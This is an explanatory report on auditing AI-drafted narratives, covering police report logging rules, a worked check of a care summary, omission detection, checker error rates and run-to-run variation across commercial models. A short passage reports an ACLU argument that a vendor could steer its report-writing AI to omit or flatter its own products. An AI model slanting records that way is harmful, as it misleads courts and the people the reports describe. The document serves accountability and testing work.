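| Hidden instructions, model version, model settings | No duty | No duty | Not among the logged fields in the guide |
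| Officer's signed statement | No duty | Require in the report | Logs the signature and the wording |

The law's definition of AI is also narrow. It covers systems that draft narratives from body-worn or in-car cameras, and systems that turn an officer's dictated report into a narrative. It apparently doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot into which an officer types notes.

When the governor signed the bill, EFF pointed out that Draft One could not then meet the duty to keep first drafts. Axon has since added a storage feature, which it scheduled for December 2025. The feature is off by default, so a California agency has to turn it on. The guide defines the stored draft as the initial version the officer reviews before inserting it into the report. It does not specify what happens to a draft the officer discards before generating another. An agency can also set the software to delete drafts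 with the recordings. If the agency keeps reports longer than recordings, that setting would destroy drafts that California law still requires it to keep, and Axon advises such agencies to leave it off.

Other changes address some of EFF's complaints. Axon (2025) announced reports that count how many drafts each user generates and how many reports they submit or copy. Axon's *FAQ* (2025) describes how the company compares drafts with submitted reports, after a language model has removed personal data, to learn how officers edit. Axon may learn from the overall pattern, but this does not give a defence lawyer both the draft and the submitted version of a client's report.

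Hidden instructions may now matter more because Axon describes a feature that learns style and formatting rules from an agency's drafts and finished reports and applies them to new drafts. Axon says the rules reflect recurring edits, not the content of reports. Still, two drafts from identical recordings could differ because the rules changed in between, so a complete record would include the version of the rules. In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Stanley (2026) argues for the American Civil Liberties Union that a company selling several police technologies has an incentive to influence how reports portray them, and could steer its AI to leave its products out or make them look good. Saved instructions would help a court check for such steering, but would not reveal a bias that the company had trained into the model.

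Practice elsewhere varies. According to EFF, Utah requires a disclaimer and an officer's certification of accuracy, and prosecutors in King County, Washington, refuse AI-assisted narratives. Several Michigan forces use Draft One while the Wayne County prosecutor works on a policy (Daily Press, *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports*, 2026). San Diego's police, who would have to follow SB 524, asked suppliers in July for information about report-writing programs (McWhinney, *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports*, 2026). In November, Grigg reported on an email about AI disclosures that prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, had sent to police agencies (*MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, 2026). Much of this activity concerns whether to use or disclose AI, but a disclosure does not show which sentences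 the model wrote.

### Results that nobody could check

Developers need records of their tests as much as users need records of individual documents. *HepDecide* (Tokatlı, 2026) describes a prototype that estimates a patient's risks from liver disease and uses a language model to write a report grounded in clinical guidelines. The paper as first submitted included scores for text quality, and three liver specialists had also rated generated reports. But the model's answers, the scores for individual queries and the raters' records had not survived, so Tokatlı withdrew the results. The published paper makes no claim about how often the narratives contain unsupported statements or whether clinicians would accept them.

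Even if those scores had survived, a reader could not have told which configuration of the system produced them. The released code gives the language model the two best-matching guideline passages. An earlier configuration used six, and no surviving record links it to the reported scores.

The prototype's risk estimates had better records. For survival among liver cancer patients, Tokatlı had reported a score of 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Running the saved model on reconstructed test data gave 0.924. The files also showed that the developers had duplicated some patients' records before separating the training and test data, so copies of one patient's record could have ended up in both. A new analysis that kept training and test patients separate scored 0.76, with wide uncertainty. For cirrhosis, a saved printout confirmed the original score of 0.98, but nobody could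 recalculate it without the input tables and individual predictions.

Nobody has shown that the withdrawn text scores were wrong, but they might have had a flaw like the one in the survival estimate. A hospital that tests a drafting tool should therefore keep every generated narrative and each reviewer's marks, because an average score can't be rechecked without them.

### Gaps in a record that looks complete

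Text pasted in from outside is hard to trace. If Mr A's care coordinator copies a paragraph from a separate chatbot into the draft, the log will list her as its author. The log also won't record her edits if she copies the draft into another records system and continues editing there, as many Draft One users do. The organisation can ask staff to state the source of pasted text, and compare the filed document with the last version in the log. The comparison will show whether the text changed after it left the system, but not who changed it.

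A log that records only the model's name omits much of what shapes a narrative. A supplier can replace the version behind that name, rewrite the system prompt or change how many passages the search returns, and the log won't show any of these changes.

The log should include every request, even when the user discards the result, because overwriting drafts hides the user's choices as well as the earlier wording. Suppose the coordinator requests three summaries, dislikes the two that recommend support at home, and keeps the one that recommends residential care. If each new draft replaces the last, it will look as if the model made only one recommendation.

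An organisation can find many of these gaps before they matter by asking a colleague who did not build the system to reassemble the request from one log and use that log to explain every difference between the raw output and the filed document.

### Keeping enough without keeping too much

A record that lets the narrative be reconstructed is also a second copy of sensitive information. Mr A's record would contain his health details, his daughter's worries and any wording about him that the team rejected. It would also show how much each staff member edits. Ojewale and colleagues warn that logs should not become a pretext for surveillance of workers or users. They advise organisations to minimise personal content and to log hashes and redacted summaries that point to fuller records under stricter access controls.

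A hash can confirm that a surviving copy of the physiotherapist's note is the one the model received, but it can't recover the note if no copy survives. A workable compromise is to keep the texts in a restricted store and put only their hashes, versions and times in the append-only log. When the retention period ends, the organisation deletes the texts and adds an entry recording who deleted them and why. The chain remains intact because no earlier entry has changed. Short notes need extra care because anyone could hash a likely phrase such as "No fracture" and look for a match. Adding a long random value to each text before hashing prevents this if the organisation stores the value with the text and deletes both together.

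Deletion rules can still destroy evidence. When a US police agency seals part of an incident and redacts the narrative, Axon's records system deletes the original AI draft. Axon suggests that agencies wanting to keep the draft download it first, which creates a copy outside the system's controls. The California Penal Code bars suppliers from selling or sharing the data they process, but lets them use it to fix faults, reduce bias and improve accuracy.

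The sensible minimum is to keep the texts behind a decision about a person for as long as that person can challenge it. Axon's wish to avoid disclosure problems is a weak reason to keep less, because the people seeking disclosure may be those the report harmed.

### The record for Mr A's narrative

Every detail here is invented. The record describes the file on the afternoon the model returned its six sentences, before anyone had checked them. Fields with nothing to report contain the word "none", because a blank could also mean that nobody had filled them in.

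| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | 16 March, 14:02, by the care coordinator; no earlier or discarded requests |
| Source notes | N1 to N5, full text and hashes in the restricted store; the coordinator selected them by hand; N4 is the version of 12 March |
| Retrieved extracts | None |
| User's prompt | "Summarise the notes for the care review in under 120 words. End with a recommendation." |
| Hidden instructions | Supplier's system prompt, version 7; full text in the restricted store under a confidentiality agreement |
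| Model and route | Model M, version 4.1, through the hospital's account with a cloud provider |
| Settings requested | Temperature 0; limit of 4,000 output tokens |
| Settings accepted | Temperature 1, which the provider fixes for this model; limit of 4,000 output tokens |
| Raw output | S1 to S6, 53 words; finished normally; 1,900 reasoning tokens, no reasoning text returned |
| Changes by software | None; the text on screen has the same hash as the raw output |
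| Edits by people | None |
| Sign-off | None; awaiting a check against the notes |

The provider used a temperature of 1 instead of 0, so chance influenced the wording more than the coordinator intended. If she now corrects S4 to say that Mr A declined the stair test, the log will record both wordings, her name and the time, and the raw output will stay unchanged.

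## Checking each statement against the notes

The record of Mr A's narrative contains both the five notes and the six sentences, so the care coordinator can compare them. She splits the narrative into claims, finds the most relevant passage in the notes for each, and labels the match. Then she checks the notes against the narrative to find what the model left out. She doesn't need software for this because the notes are short.

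### Splitting the narrative into claims

A sentence can be partly right, and a single verdict on it would hide which part is wrong. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search tool, gives the example of a sentence that advises someone to call a provider because a charge may be reversible and other users have disputed theirs successfully. The paper counts three claims in it: the advice, the statement about the charge and the report of other people's success.

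Each claim has to make sense on its own, so the coordinator writes it out in full, with its dates, negatives and qualifications. Just writing the claims out exposes a problem in S3, where "He has fallen twice before this year" could mean two falls earlier this year or two falls before the year began. N3 supports only the first reading. She could also split claims too finely. If she separated "walks 20 metres" from "with a frame", the first half would suggest that Mr A walks unaided.

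Reasons need checking separately from the facts they explain. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025) describes an AI-written summary that attributed a decision to increase a patient's diabetes medication to worsening control. The dose had gone up, so a checker who looked up only the dose would have passed the sentence. But it had gone up only because the patient had tolerated the lower dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would have shown worsening control.

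A list of claims can't capture everything a summary implies. S5 mentions that amlodipine can cause dizziness. Because the summary is about a fall, a reader may conclude that the drug contributed to it, although S5 doesn't say so. The coordinator can only note the implication in the margin.

She counts twelve claims in the narrative: five in S1, two each in S4 and S5, and one in each of the other sentences.

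### Labelling the claims

For each claim, the coordinator copies out the closest passage in the notes word for word, because a reader can easily misremember a note as agreeing with the narrative. She then chooses one of five labels.

| Label | When it applies | Usual correction |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The notes state the claim or plainly imply it | None |
| Distorted | A note covers the same matter, but the claim changes its meaning | Restore the note's meaning |
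| Contradicted | A note states the opposite | Correct the claim, or ask the note's author if the notes disagree |
| Not in the notes | No note states or implies the claim | Delete it, or find a source and name it |
| Source of the information lost | A note attributes the information to someone, but the claim presents it as established | Name the person again |

Mr A's narrative contains no outright contradictions, but clinicians found some in GPT-4's summaries of emergency department visits. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, list a summary that reported a negative examination as positive. They also list errors that fit "distorted" better. One summary gave the interim plan from a shift handover as the final plan, when the final plan was to discharge the patient. Another error involved a painkiller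 that staff ordered but the patient never received.

| Claim | Closest passage | Label |
|---|---|---|
| S1: 78; lives alone; fell in kitchen; on 9 March; no loss of consciousness | N1 for the first two, N2 for the rest | Supported (all five) |
| S2: no fracture | N3: "No fracture" | Supported |
| S3: two earlier falls this year | N3: "daughter reports two earlier falls this year" | Source of the information lost |
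| S4: walks 20 metres with a frame | N4: "Walks 20 metres with a frame" | Supported |
| S4: could not manage stairs | N4: "declined the stair test" | Distorted |
| S5: takes amlodipine | N1: "takes amlodipine" | Supported |
| S5: amlodipine can cause dizziness | None | Not in the notes |
| S6: would benefit from residential care | None | Not in the notes |

Eight of the twelve claims are supported. The other four need different corrections. In S3, the model stated the daughter's report as fact. She may well be right, but the care team might want to ask whether she saw the falls or heard about them, and the narrative doesn't show that the information came from her.

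S4 is more serious. Mr A might have declined the test because he was tired, in pain or afraid of falling, or because his home has no stairs. "Could not manage stairs" presents his choice as a finding about his ability, and it also strengthens the case for residential care.

The statement about dizziness is true even though it isn't in the notes, and the model could have written it from training. The coordinator can keep the statement if she cites a drug reference, but deleting it would be safer because no note mentions dizziness. S6 is a recommendation, so the team has to decide whether it agrees and write its own reasons.

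Some claims don't fit neatly under one label. If the narrative had described Mr A as having high blood pressure, a clinician might accept this as an obvious inference from his amlodipine, but doctors also prescribe the drug for angina. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) criticises earlier evaluations of clinical notes for applying strict factual criteria that don't allow for clinical inference. That criticism is fair for a published error rate, but for a single document it is safer to mark the inference and let a clinician decide whether to accept it, because an inference that is usually sound can be wrong about this patient.

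In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that labels whether each sentence quotes its source, compresses it or draws an inference from it. They found that models were good at identifying the source of a quotation but struggled with inferences. A reviewer short of time could therefore check the inferences first.

### Reading the notes for omissions

The coordinator cannot find omissions by checking the twelve claims, so she also lists the facts in the notes and looks for each one in the narrative. The notes also contain twelve facts. Eight appear intact, and two appear in altered form (the earlier falls and the stair test). The narrative omits the remaining two, which make up the whole of N5. These are that Mr A wants to go home and that his daughter is worried.

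Mr A's wish to go home is the worst omission because the narrative recommends residential care. Even if the coordinator corrected S3, S4 and S5, the team would still read that recommendation without learning that he doesn't want it. A summary of a long file has to omit something, so a useful test is whether a reader who knew the missing fact might decide differently.

Software can help with long files by identifying the important facts and then checking which of them the summary covers. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences from the notes clinicians would include in their own summaries. For a new patient, the model picks the 100 highest-ranked sentences, and a language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers them. This takes under 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents per summary.

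Two clinicians then reviewed the ten strongest candidate omissions for each of 25 AI-written summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 important omissions per summary, but both agreed on only 2.84. When a language model ranked importance instead, the figures were 3.32 and 0.68. Even clinicians evidently disagree about what a summary should contain.

The method learns what clinicians have usually written down, so if they seldom mentioned patients' wishes in this kind of summary, it would probably rank Mr A's wish low. It can also miss many other important sentences. On the test admissions, its top 100 contained on average about 52% of the sentences labelled important. Lin and colleagues did not measure what share of all omissions their system found, because clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission.

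In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) set a limit on the omissions that their system may miss, and the system shows the reviewer as many source sentences as it needs to stay within that limit. It showed less than a third of the source for short radiology reports and transcripts of consultations, but 62% to 66% for hospital records, where it may save the reviewer little reading.

People reading without help also miss omissions. In a small trial by Bedi and colleagues, three clinicians looking for missing content highlighted only about half of the content that GPT-5 had labelled as important and omitted. An organisation that wants certain facts in every summary would do better to give the coordinator a short, fixed list of them, including the patient's wishes, than to rely on her noticing what is missing.

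### How common these errors are

Recent evaluations of clinical summaries report very different rates. Lin and colleagues cite the GPT-4 review by Williams and colleagues and another by Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026), a review of AI literacy among health workers, reports the results of a large manual check by Asgari and colleagues.

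| Evaluation | Material | Unsupported content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 12,999 sentences, 18 configurations | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4 emergency summaries | In 42% of summaries | In 47% of summaries |
| Kahl and colleagues | 147 chart summaries | 5 in total | 46 in total |
| Bedi and colleagues | Four clinical datasets, summaries by Llama 3.3 | 4.4% to 8.5% of summary sentences | 9.3% to 61.0% of source sentences |
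| Lin and colleagues | 25 hospital summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not measured | 5.64 per summary confirmed by at least one clinician |

Part of the spread comes from counting different things. A rate per sentence looks much smaller than a rate per document. If 1.47% of sentences are unsupported and the errors occur independently, the chance that a 30-sentence note contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 0.36,

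or 36%, which is not far from the 42% for GPT-4. Asgari and colleagues judged 44% of the unsupported statements they found to be significant, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment.

How people search for omissions also affects the count. Clinicians in Kahl and colleagues' study flagged about one omission for every three summaries. Lin and colleagues gave clinicians ten possible omissions to judge for each summary, and the clinicians confirmed more than five of them. The summaries also differed, but people find more omissions when somebody points to them. They may also confirm too many, and Lin and colleagues didn't include unimportant sentences to test this.

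The highest omission rate, 61%, depends heavily on what GPT-5 labelled important. It comes from discharge records ten times as long as their summaries, and no summary that short could be expected to cover so much material. The 42% figure is flawed because it includes 15 cases in which GPT-4 filled in words that were redacted from the notes, an error that would not arise with a complete file.

Omissions outnumbered unsupported statements in every evaluation that measured both, so a hospital that checks only what its summaries contain is probably missing the more common error. The exact rates are less useful because they come from particular hospitals and mostly from models that suppliers have since replaced, so a hospital needs a sample from its own deployment. It should check some clinician-written summaries in the same way, because *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored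 summaries* found mistakes in both kinds.

### Finding passages by similarity and keywords

Somebody has to find the right passage before anyone can compare it with a claim, and in a file of several hundred pages that takes longer than the comparison. Many tools therefore match sentences automatically. An embedding model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that sentences about similar things get similar vectors. The software then calculates the cosine similarity of two vectors a and b,

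cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. A score of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction.

S4 shows the flaw in using this score as a check. Suppose a crude embedding has four numbers, which stand for walking with a frame, stairs, refusing and being unable. N4 might be (3, 2, 1, 0), because it covers the frame and the stairs and mentions a refusal. S4 would be (3, 2, 0, 1), because it replaces the refusal with inability. Their similarity is 13 ÷ 14, or 0.93. Testing the stairs claim separately helps only a little, since (0, 2, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 1) score 4 ÷ 5, or 0.80. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers without such clear meanings, and their scores would differ, but they have the same problem because the two sentences are nearly identical apart from the one word that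 matters. Similarity measures whether two sentences are about the same thing, so it can miss a distorted claim, which is nearly always about the same thing as its source.

*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes a tool for clinicians that uses this method. When a clinician clicks on a sentence in a summary, the tool opens the original note, scrolls to the most similar sentence and highlights it. It classes the summary sentence as verified if the similarity is at least 0.70. The developers chose this threshold after clinicians reviewed the quality of the matches, but they did not formally validate it. S4 in the toy example would easily pass this threshold.

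Forty-six clinicians, including medical students, tried the tool on two invented patient charts and gave it a mean usability score of 86.25 out of 100. Several said it saved them a lot of searching. The study did not measure how many errors they caught. The researchers had refined the summaries beforehand with feedback from clinicians, and they did not report planting errors to see who would find them. A coordinator who clicked on S4 and read the highlighted line would see the word "declined", so the link is useful even when the verdict is wrong. However, she may not click if the sentence is classed as verified.

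The tool also shows only one source sentence for each summary sentence. Its summaries never combine several notes in one sentence, but Mr A's do. S1 relies on both N1 and N2, so a single link would leave some of its claims unchecked.

Keyword retrieval is older and easier to understand. It ranks passages by the words they share with the claim, usually giving rare words more weight. It is good at finding drug names and dates, but it can miss a passage that uses different words, such as "hypertension" for "high blood pressure". It also doesn't check whether a passage supports the claim. A search for S5 would rank N1 first because both contain "amlodipine", although N1 doesn't mention dizziness.

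Both methods are reasonable ways to find passages to check. But if the search misses the right passage, whoever judges the claim next may label it "not in the notes" even though the notes support it. A good match also doesn't show that the model used that passage when it wrote the sentence.

### Models that judge support

An entailment model takes a passage and a claim and estimates whether the passage implies the claim, contradicts it or does neither. This is much closer to what the coordinator does. Declining a test doesn't imply being unable to do it, so a good entailment model should flag S4. It could still pass S3 if it treats the daughter's report as enough to establish the falls. These models also make more mistakes when a claim paraphrases its source heavily or combines several passages, as summaries do.

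The newest option is to use a second language model as a judge. Software prompts it with the notes and a claim to check whether the notes support the claim. The judge can handle paraphrase and combine several notes, but it also has knowledge from training, so it might pass the statement about dizziness because it is true, even if the notes don't support it. One precaution is to make the judge quote the passage it relies on and have ordinary software confirm that the quotation appears in the notes.

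Bedi and colleagues compared these methods by how much work each would leave for a reviewer. They set every checker to allow at most a 15% risk that a summary contains an unsupported sentence the checker did not flag. On summaries of hospital stays, GPT-5-mini as judge had to flag 13.5% of the sentences to meet that limit, an entailment model 61.2%, and sentence similarity 84.8%. The result for judges depended on the model used, since a small open language model had to flag every sentence.

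GPT-5-mini may have had an advantage, because the labels that defined an error came from GPT-5, a model of the same family. Clinicians' labels are a better test. On 46 documents that clinicians had annotated, the judge flagged 73 of the 83 sentences (88%) they had marked as unsupported. But when Bedi and colleagues asked it each question five times, the share of unanimous answers ranged from 63% to 90%.

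Language model judges do worse on broad questions. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, Burn, Zwick and colleagues (2026) asked nine physicians and a language model judge to rate the overall quality of AI-written discharge notes. Pairs of physicians agreed on which of two systems had done better in 62% to 74% of comparisons. The judge agreed with individual physicians in only 46% to 58%, where chance would be 50%. When physicians disagree about what a good note is, a judge has no clear standard to meet. Whether the notes support a specific claim is a much easier question to answer.

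### What a checker's error rate means

Goyal and colleagues ran two checkers on the same 2,000 claims from Reddit's search answers. MiniCheck, a model built to test factual consistency, flagged 28.8% as unsupported, while GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, flagged 11.0%. Both flagged 8.7%, and at least one flagged 31.1%. An organisation could report an error rate of 9%, 11%, 29% or 31% for the same text, depending on which checker it used and how it combined the results. Goyal and colleagues conclude that they cannot identify the true rate. It could even be below 8.7%, because both checkers can wrongly flag the same claim.

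Comparing a checker's verdicts with people's gives firmer numbers, but they depend on how the researchers chose the sample. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GANDR*, describe a system that drafts legal answers and checks each claim against the passage it cites. Two law-trained annotators labelled 148 claims without seeing the tool's verdicts, and agreed on 131. On those 131 claims, the tool had a precision of 0.802, so about 80% of the claims it flagged were faulty, and a recall of 0.875, so it flagged 87.5% of the faulty claims.

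The tool gives each claim one of four verdicts: supported, partly supported, unsupported or wrongly cited. The researchers took 37 claims from each verdict to have enough examples of all four. Every verdict except "supported" counts as a flag, so the tool had flagged three-quarters of the sample, whereas in ordinary use most claims would probably pass. Any faults the tool misses are among the claims it passed, which make up only a quarter of the sample.

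The published figures fit 77 correct flags, 19 false alarms, 11 missed faults and 24 claims rightly passed. Recall is the number of correct flags divided by all the faults:

77 ÷ (77 + 11) = 0.875.

But 11 of the 35 claims that the tool passed were faulty. Suppose a hospital runs a checker with the same error rates on 1,000 claims, and it flags 100 of them. About 80 of the flags would be correct. If 11 in every 35 of the other 900 claims were faulty, the checker would have missed about 283 faults, and its recall would be

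80 ÷ (80 + 283) ≈ 0.22.

True recall might be much higher, because thirty-five claims are too few to establish the fault rate and a good drafting model would leave fewer faults to miss. If only 1 in 100 of the passed claims were faulty, recall would be about 0.90. A hospital can estimate its own rate by having somebody check a random sample of the claims that its tool passed. If staff check only flagged claims, they will find false alarms but not missed faults.

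The annotators also judged the claims as the tool had split them, so any claim it dropped while splitting doesn't count as a miss. Its four verdicts were unreliable, matching the annotators' labels only 45.8% of the time. The tool often detected that something was wrong with a claim but couldn't reliably identify the problem. It makes sense to use such a tool to choose which claims a person checks first, and to have the person assign the labels.

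Statements that something is absent need particular care. S2 is easy to check because N3 states that Mr A has no fracture. But if the narrative said that he had never had a stroke, and no note mentioned one, the coordinator would have to read the whole file. Even then, she would know only that nobody had recorded a stroke. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their verdicts don't yet handle such claims properly.

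### Copying fixed details by rule

No checker is needed for errors the model has no chance to make. *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization*, an engineering account Microsoft published in June 2026, describes a system that turns industrial shift logs into structured summaries for the next crew. At first the engineers gave the model a whole log and asked for the whole summary. Every output had a valid file format, but none had content in every required section.

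The engineers then listed every field in the summary and checked whether the log already contained its value. It did for more than half the fields: times, entry numbers, severity levels and the operators' own descriptions. Ordinary software now copies these values. The model only makes the decisions that need interpretation, such as how to classify an event or whether a problem was still active, and it must cite a log entry number for each answer. When software combines the copied values with the model's output, it always keeps the copied value and records any discrepancy.

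This raised the share of complete summaries to 47%. The remaining failures all came from shifts in which the operator had logged no conditions and the system had left the sections blank. After the engineers changed the system to state what it had examined and that it had found nothing, all the summaries passed. However, they tested it on only 15 invented logs, and a complete summary can still contain wrong classifications. Microsoft describes the last step, in which the model links its conclusions to log entries, as the least validated part.

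A care review could use the same division. Software could copy Mr A's age, the date of his fall, his medication and the 20 metres straight from the record. If the physiotherapist's form offered "completed", "unable" and "declined" as results for the stair test, software could also copy "declined", which would keep the error in S4 out of that field. A required field for the patient's wishes would contain either "wants to go home" or "none recorded", so staff could tell whether the patient had stated no wish or the summary had omitted it.

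Copying facts with software works only where staff record them in separate fields, and much of a case file is free text. The software will also copy any wrong dates in those fields. If the model still writes a paragraph about the stair test beneath the copied fields, it can distort the result, so someone still has to check that paragraph.

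## Repeating the same request to measure chance variation

The coordinator's check against the notes found four claims that needed attention in one narrative about Mr A. The check can't show whether the next draft would contain the same faults, or why the model recommended residential care. A reviewer investigates such questions by changing the request, for instance by deleting the physiotherapist's note, and comparing the new narrative with the old one. But the narrative can also change when the request stays the same.

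Suppose the model recommends residential care in 70% of its narratives from these notes. Two runs of the identical request would then disagree about the recommendation with a probability of

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

If the coordinator deleted a note, sent the request once and found that the recommendation was gone, she couldn't tell whether the deletion had caused the change. She first needs the baseline rate of each claim, which is how often it appears when she repeats the identical request. Each repeat has to start a new conversation, because asking again in the same one makes the earlier draft part of the input.

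### Temperature, seeds and batches

Some of the variation is deliberate, because the sampling routine picks tokens at random. Two settings, the seed and the temperature, are meant to control this. The seed is a number that starts the random number generator, so the same seed should give the same series of picks. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token.

In practice, neither a temperature of zero nor a fixed seed guarantees identical text. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a study of software that finds identifying details in clinical notes, ran its three best configurations five times each at temperature zero through Amazon's Bedrock service. The results still varied, and Bedrock's interface had no seed setting.

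*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) traces the main cause to rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to 10²⁰, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model does many additions to score each token. To save time, the provider processes several customers' requests in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order of those additions. The scores for Mr A's narrative can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

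These differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, they can change which one the model outputs and therefore the text that follows. Thinking Machines sent an open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 had Feynman born in "Queens, New York" and eight had "New York City". Fixing the random seed would not have helped, because the probabilities had shifted.

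Batch-invariant serving remedies this by keeping the order of additions the same whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 texts were identical. However, it is slower than standard serving. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard software and 42 seconds on the faster of two batch-invariant versions.

Hardware can also affect a model's answers. In *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models*, D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues (2026) ran medical models with random sampling turned off on two computers with different graphics processors and software builds. The models' answers shifted by a statistically significant amount, but their accuracy stayed about the same, so an average score would have hidden the change.

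### Fourteen commercial deployments

A customer can't see how a provider batches requests, but can measure the effect on the output. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) did this in October 2026 for seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He accessed each model through two routes, such as the developer's own interface and a cloud service, for a total of 14 deployments.

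The task was to judge whether public documents about a blood glucose meter met a requirement from FDA guidance. Each answer had a label ("satisfied", "not satisfied" or "cannot determine"), a short reason and quotations from the documents. Suzuki sent each deployment the same 70 prompts five times a day on two consecutive days. He asked for a temperature and seed of zero wherever the interface accepted them, and left the reasoning setting at the provider's default.

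One requirement was that a study include at least two meters, with at least 10 measurements per glucose level on each. In five runs on the same day, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "satisfied" once, "not satisfied" once and "cannot determine" three times. The two definite answers cited different studies within the same document.

The table gives selected results as the number of prompts, out of 70, for which the five runs from the first day were not all the same.

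| Deployment | Request for temperature zero | Label changed | Cited passages changed | Any text changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | Rejected | 18 | 25 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | Rejected | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic | Rejected | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic | Rejected | 13 | 42 | 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic | Accepted | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Bedrock | Accepted | 0 | 1 | 2 |
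| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google's Gemini API | Ignored | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Suzuki's own server | Accepted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All 14 commercial deployments changed their text on at least one prompt, and 12 changed at least one label over the two days. Eight rejected temperature zero, and the four Google deployments accepted the setting but ignored it. An organisation whose procedure says "set the temperature to zero" may therefore be relying on a setting that its model rejects or ignores.

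In 12 of the 14, the cited passages changed on more prompts than the label did. An auditor who later reruns a request and gets the same label might take this as confirmation of the original decision, even when the new answer relies on different evidence.

Suzuki also tested some likely explanations. He could reduce the model's reasoning in eight deployments, and when he did, the label changed on more prompts in seven of them. With GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's interface, the number rose from 14 to 42. When the prompts were much shorter, nine deployments still changed their text on nearly every one. With Gemini 3.6 Flash through the Gemini API, the labels stayed the same, but the text depended on whether Google had reused stored work from an earlier request. Two runs from the same day almost always differed in their text if Google had reused work for only one of them, and almost never if it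 had reused work for neither.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was much more consistent through Bedrock than through Anthropic's own interface, even with the same model version and settings, so the record for Mr A's narrative includes the route used to reach the model. Gemini 3.8 Flash's labels were identical across all five runs on each day, but one or two labels, depending on the route, changed between days. Testing on a single day would have missed this variation.

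The self-hosted Gemma model, served with batch invariance, returned byte-identical output for each repeated prompt across 700 runs over two days. To test the effect of batching, Suzuki sent the prompts from eight senders at once. The output stayed the same with batch invariance on, but with it off, the text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label on five. Batch invariance made the job take 18% longer. Identical output also depended on the hardware. When Suzuki moved his whole assessment system to a different graphics processor, 30 of 650 labels changed even though the prompts were identical.

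The study measured reproducibility, not accuracy, so a deployment that gave the same wrong label every time would have scored perfectly. Suzuki works for GFLOPS, a Tokyo company that sells the assessment system containing the self-hosted model, and he is the inventor on a patent application for that system. Nobody outside the company has yet reproduced the system's results. The commercial measurements are easier for others to repeat because they need only ordinary customer access. Their rates don't apply to care summaries, because a choice among three labels leaves much less room for variation than a page of prose.

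With a fully reproducible system, each claim's baseline rate for a given request is either 0% or 100%, so one run is enough to find it. A reviewer still can't treat every difference after a change as meaningful. If a different processor can alter a label, a trivial edit to the notes might too.

### How many repeats are enough

If a claim appears in a share p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a claim that appears in 5% of runs, 20 repeats give

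0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36,

so a reviewer who reads 20 narratives has a 36% chance of never seeing it. She would need 59 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This is a serious limit if the rare claim is an invented allergy.

By the same formula, if the label changes on none of 70 prompts, the true share of prompts with changing labels could still be as high as 4.2%, because setting (1 − p)⁷⁰ equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.042. Suzuki gives this limit for his own zero counts, but it may be too low because it treats the 70 prompts as independent. They came from only 49 combinations of device and requirement, and 49 independent prompts would give a limit of 5.9%.

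| Repeats | Chance of missing a claim that appears in 5% of runs | Highest true rate still plausible if the claim never appears |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 45% |
| 20 | 36% | 14% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 3% |

Comparing two versions of a request takes more runs than spotting a claim once, because both rates are uncertain. If a claim's baseline rate is 70% and deleting a note lowers it to 20%, about 15 runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rate falls only to 40%, the reviewer needs about 42 runs of each. Twenty repeats are a reasonable start for finding large effects but too few to rule out small ones.

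These calculations assume that the runs are independent. Twenty requests within ten minutes may all reach the same server under similar load, and they can't reveal a change that occurs overnight. Spreading them over several days and different times of day is better.

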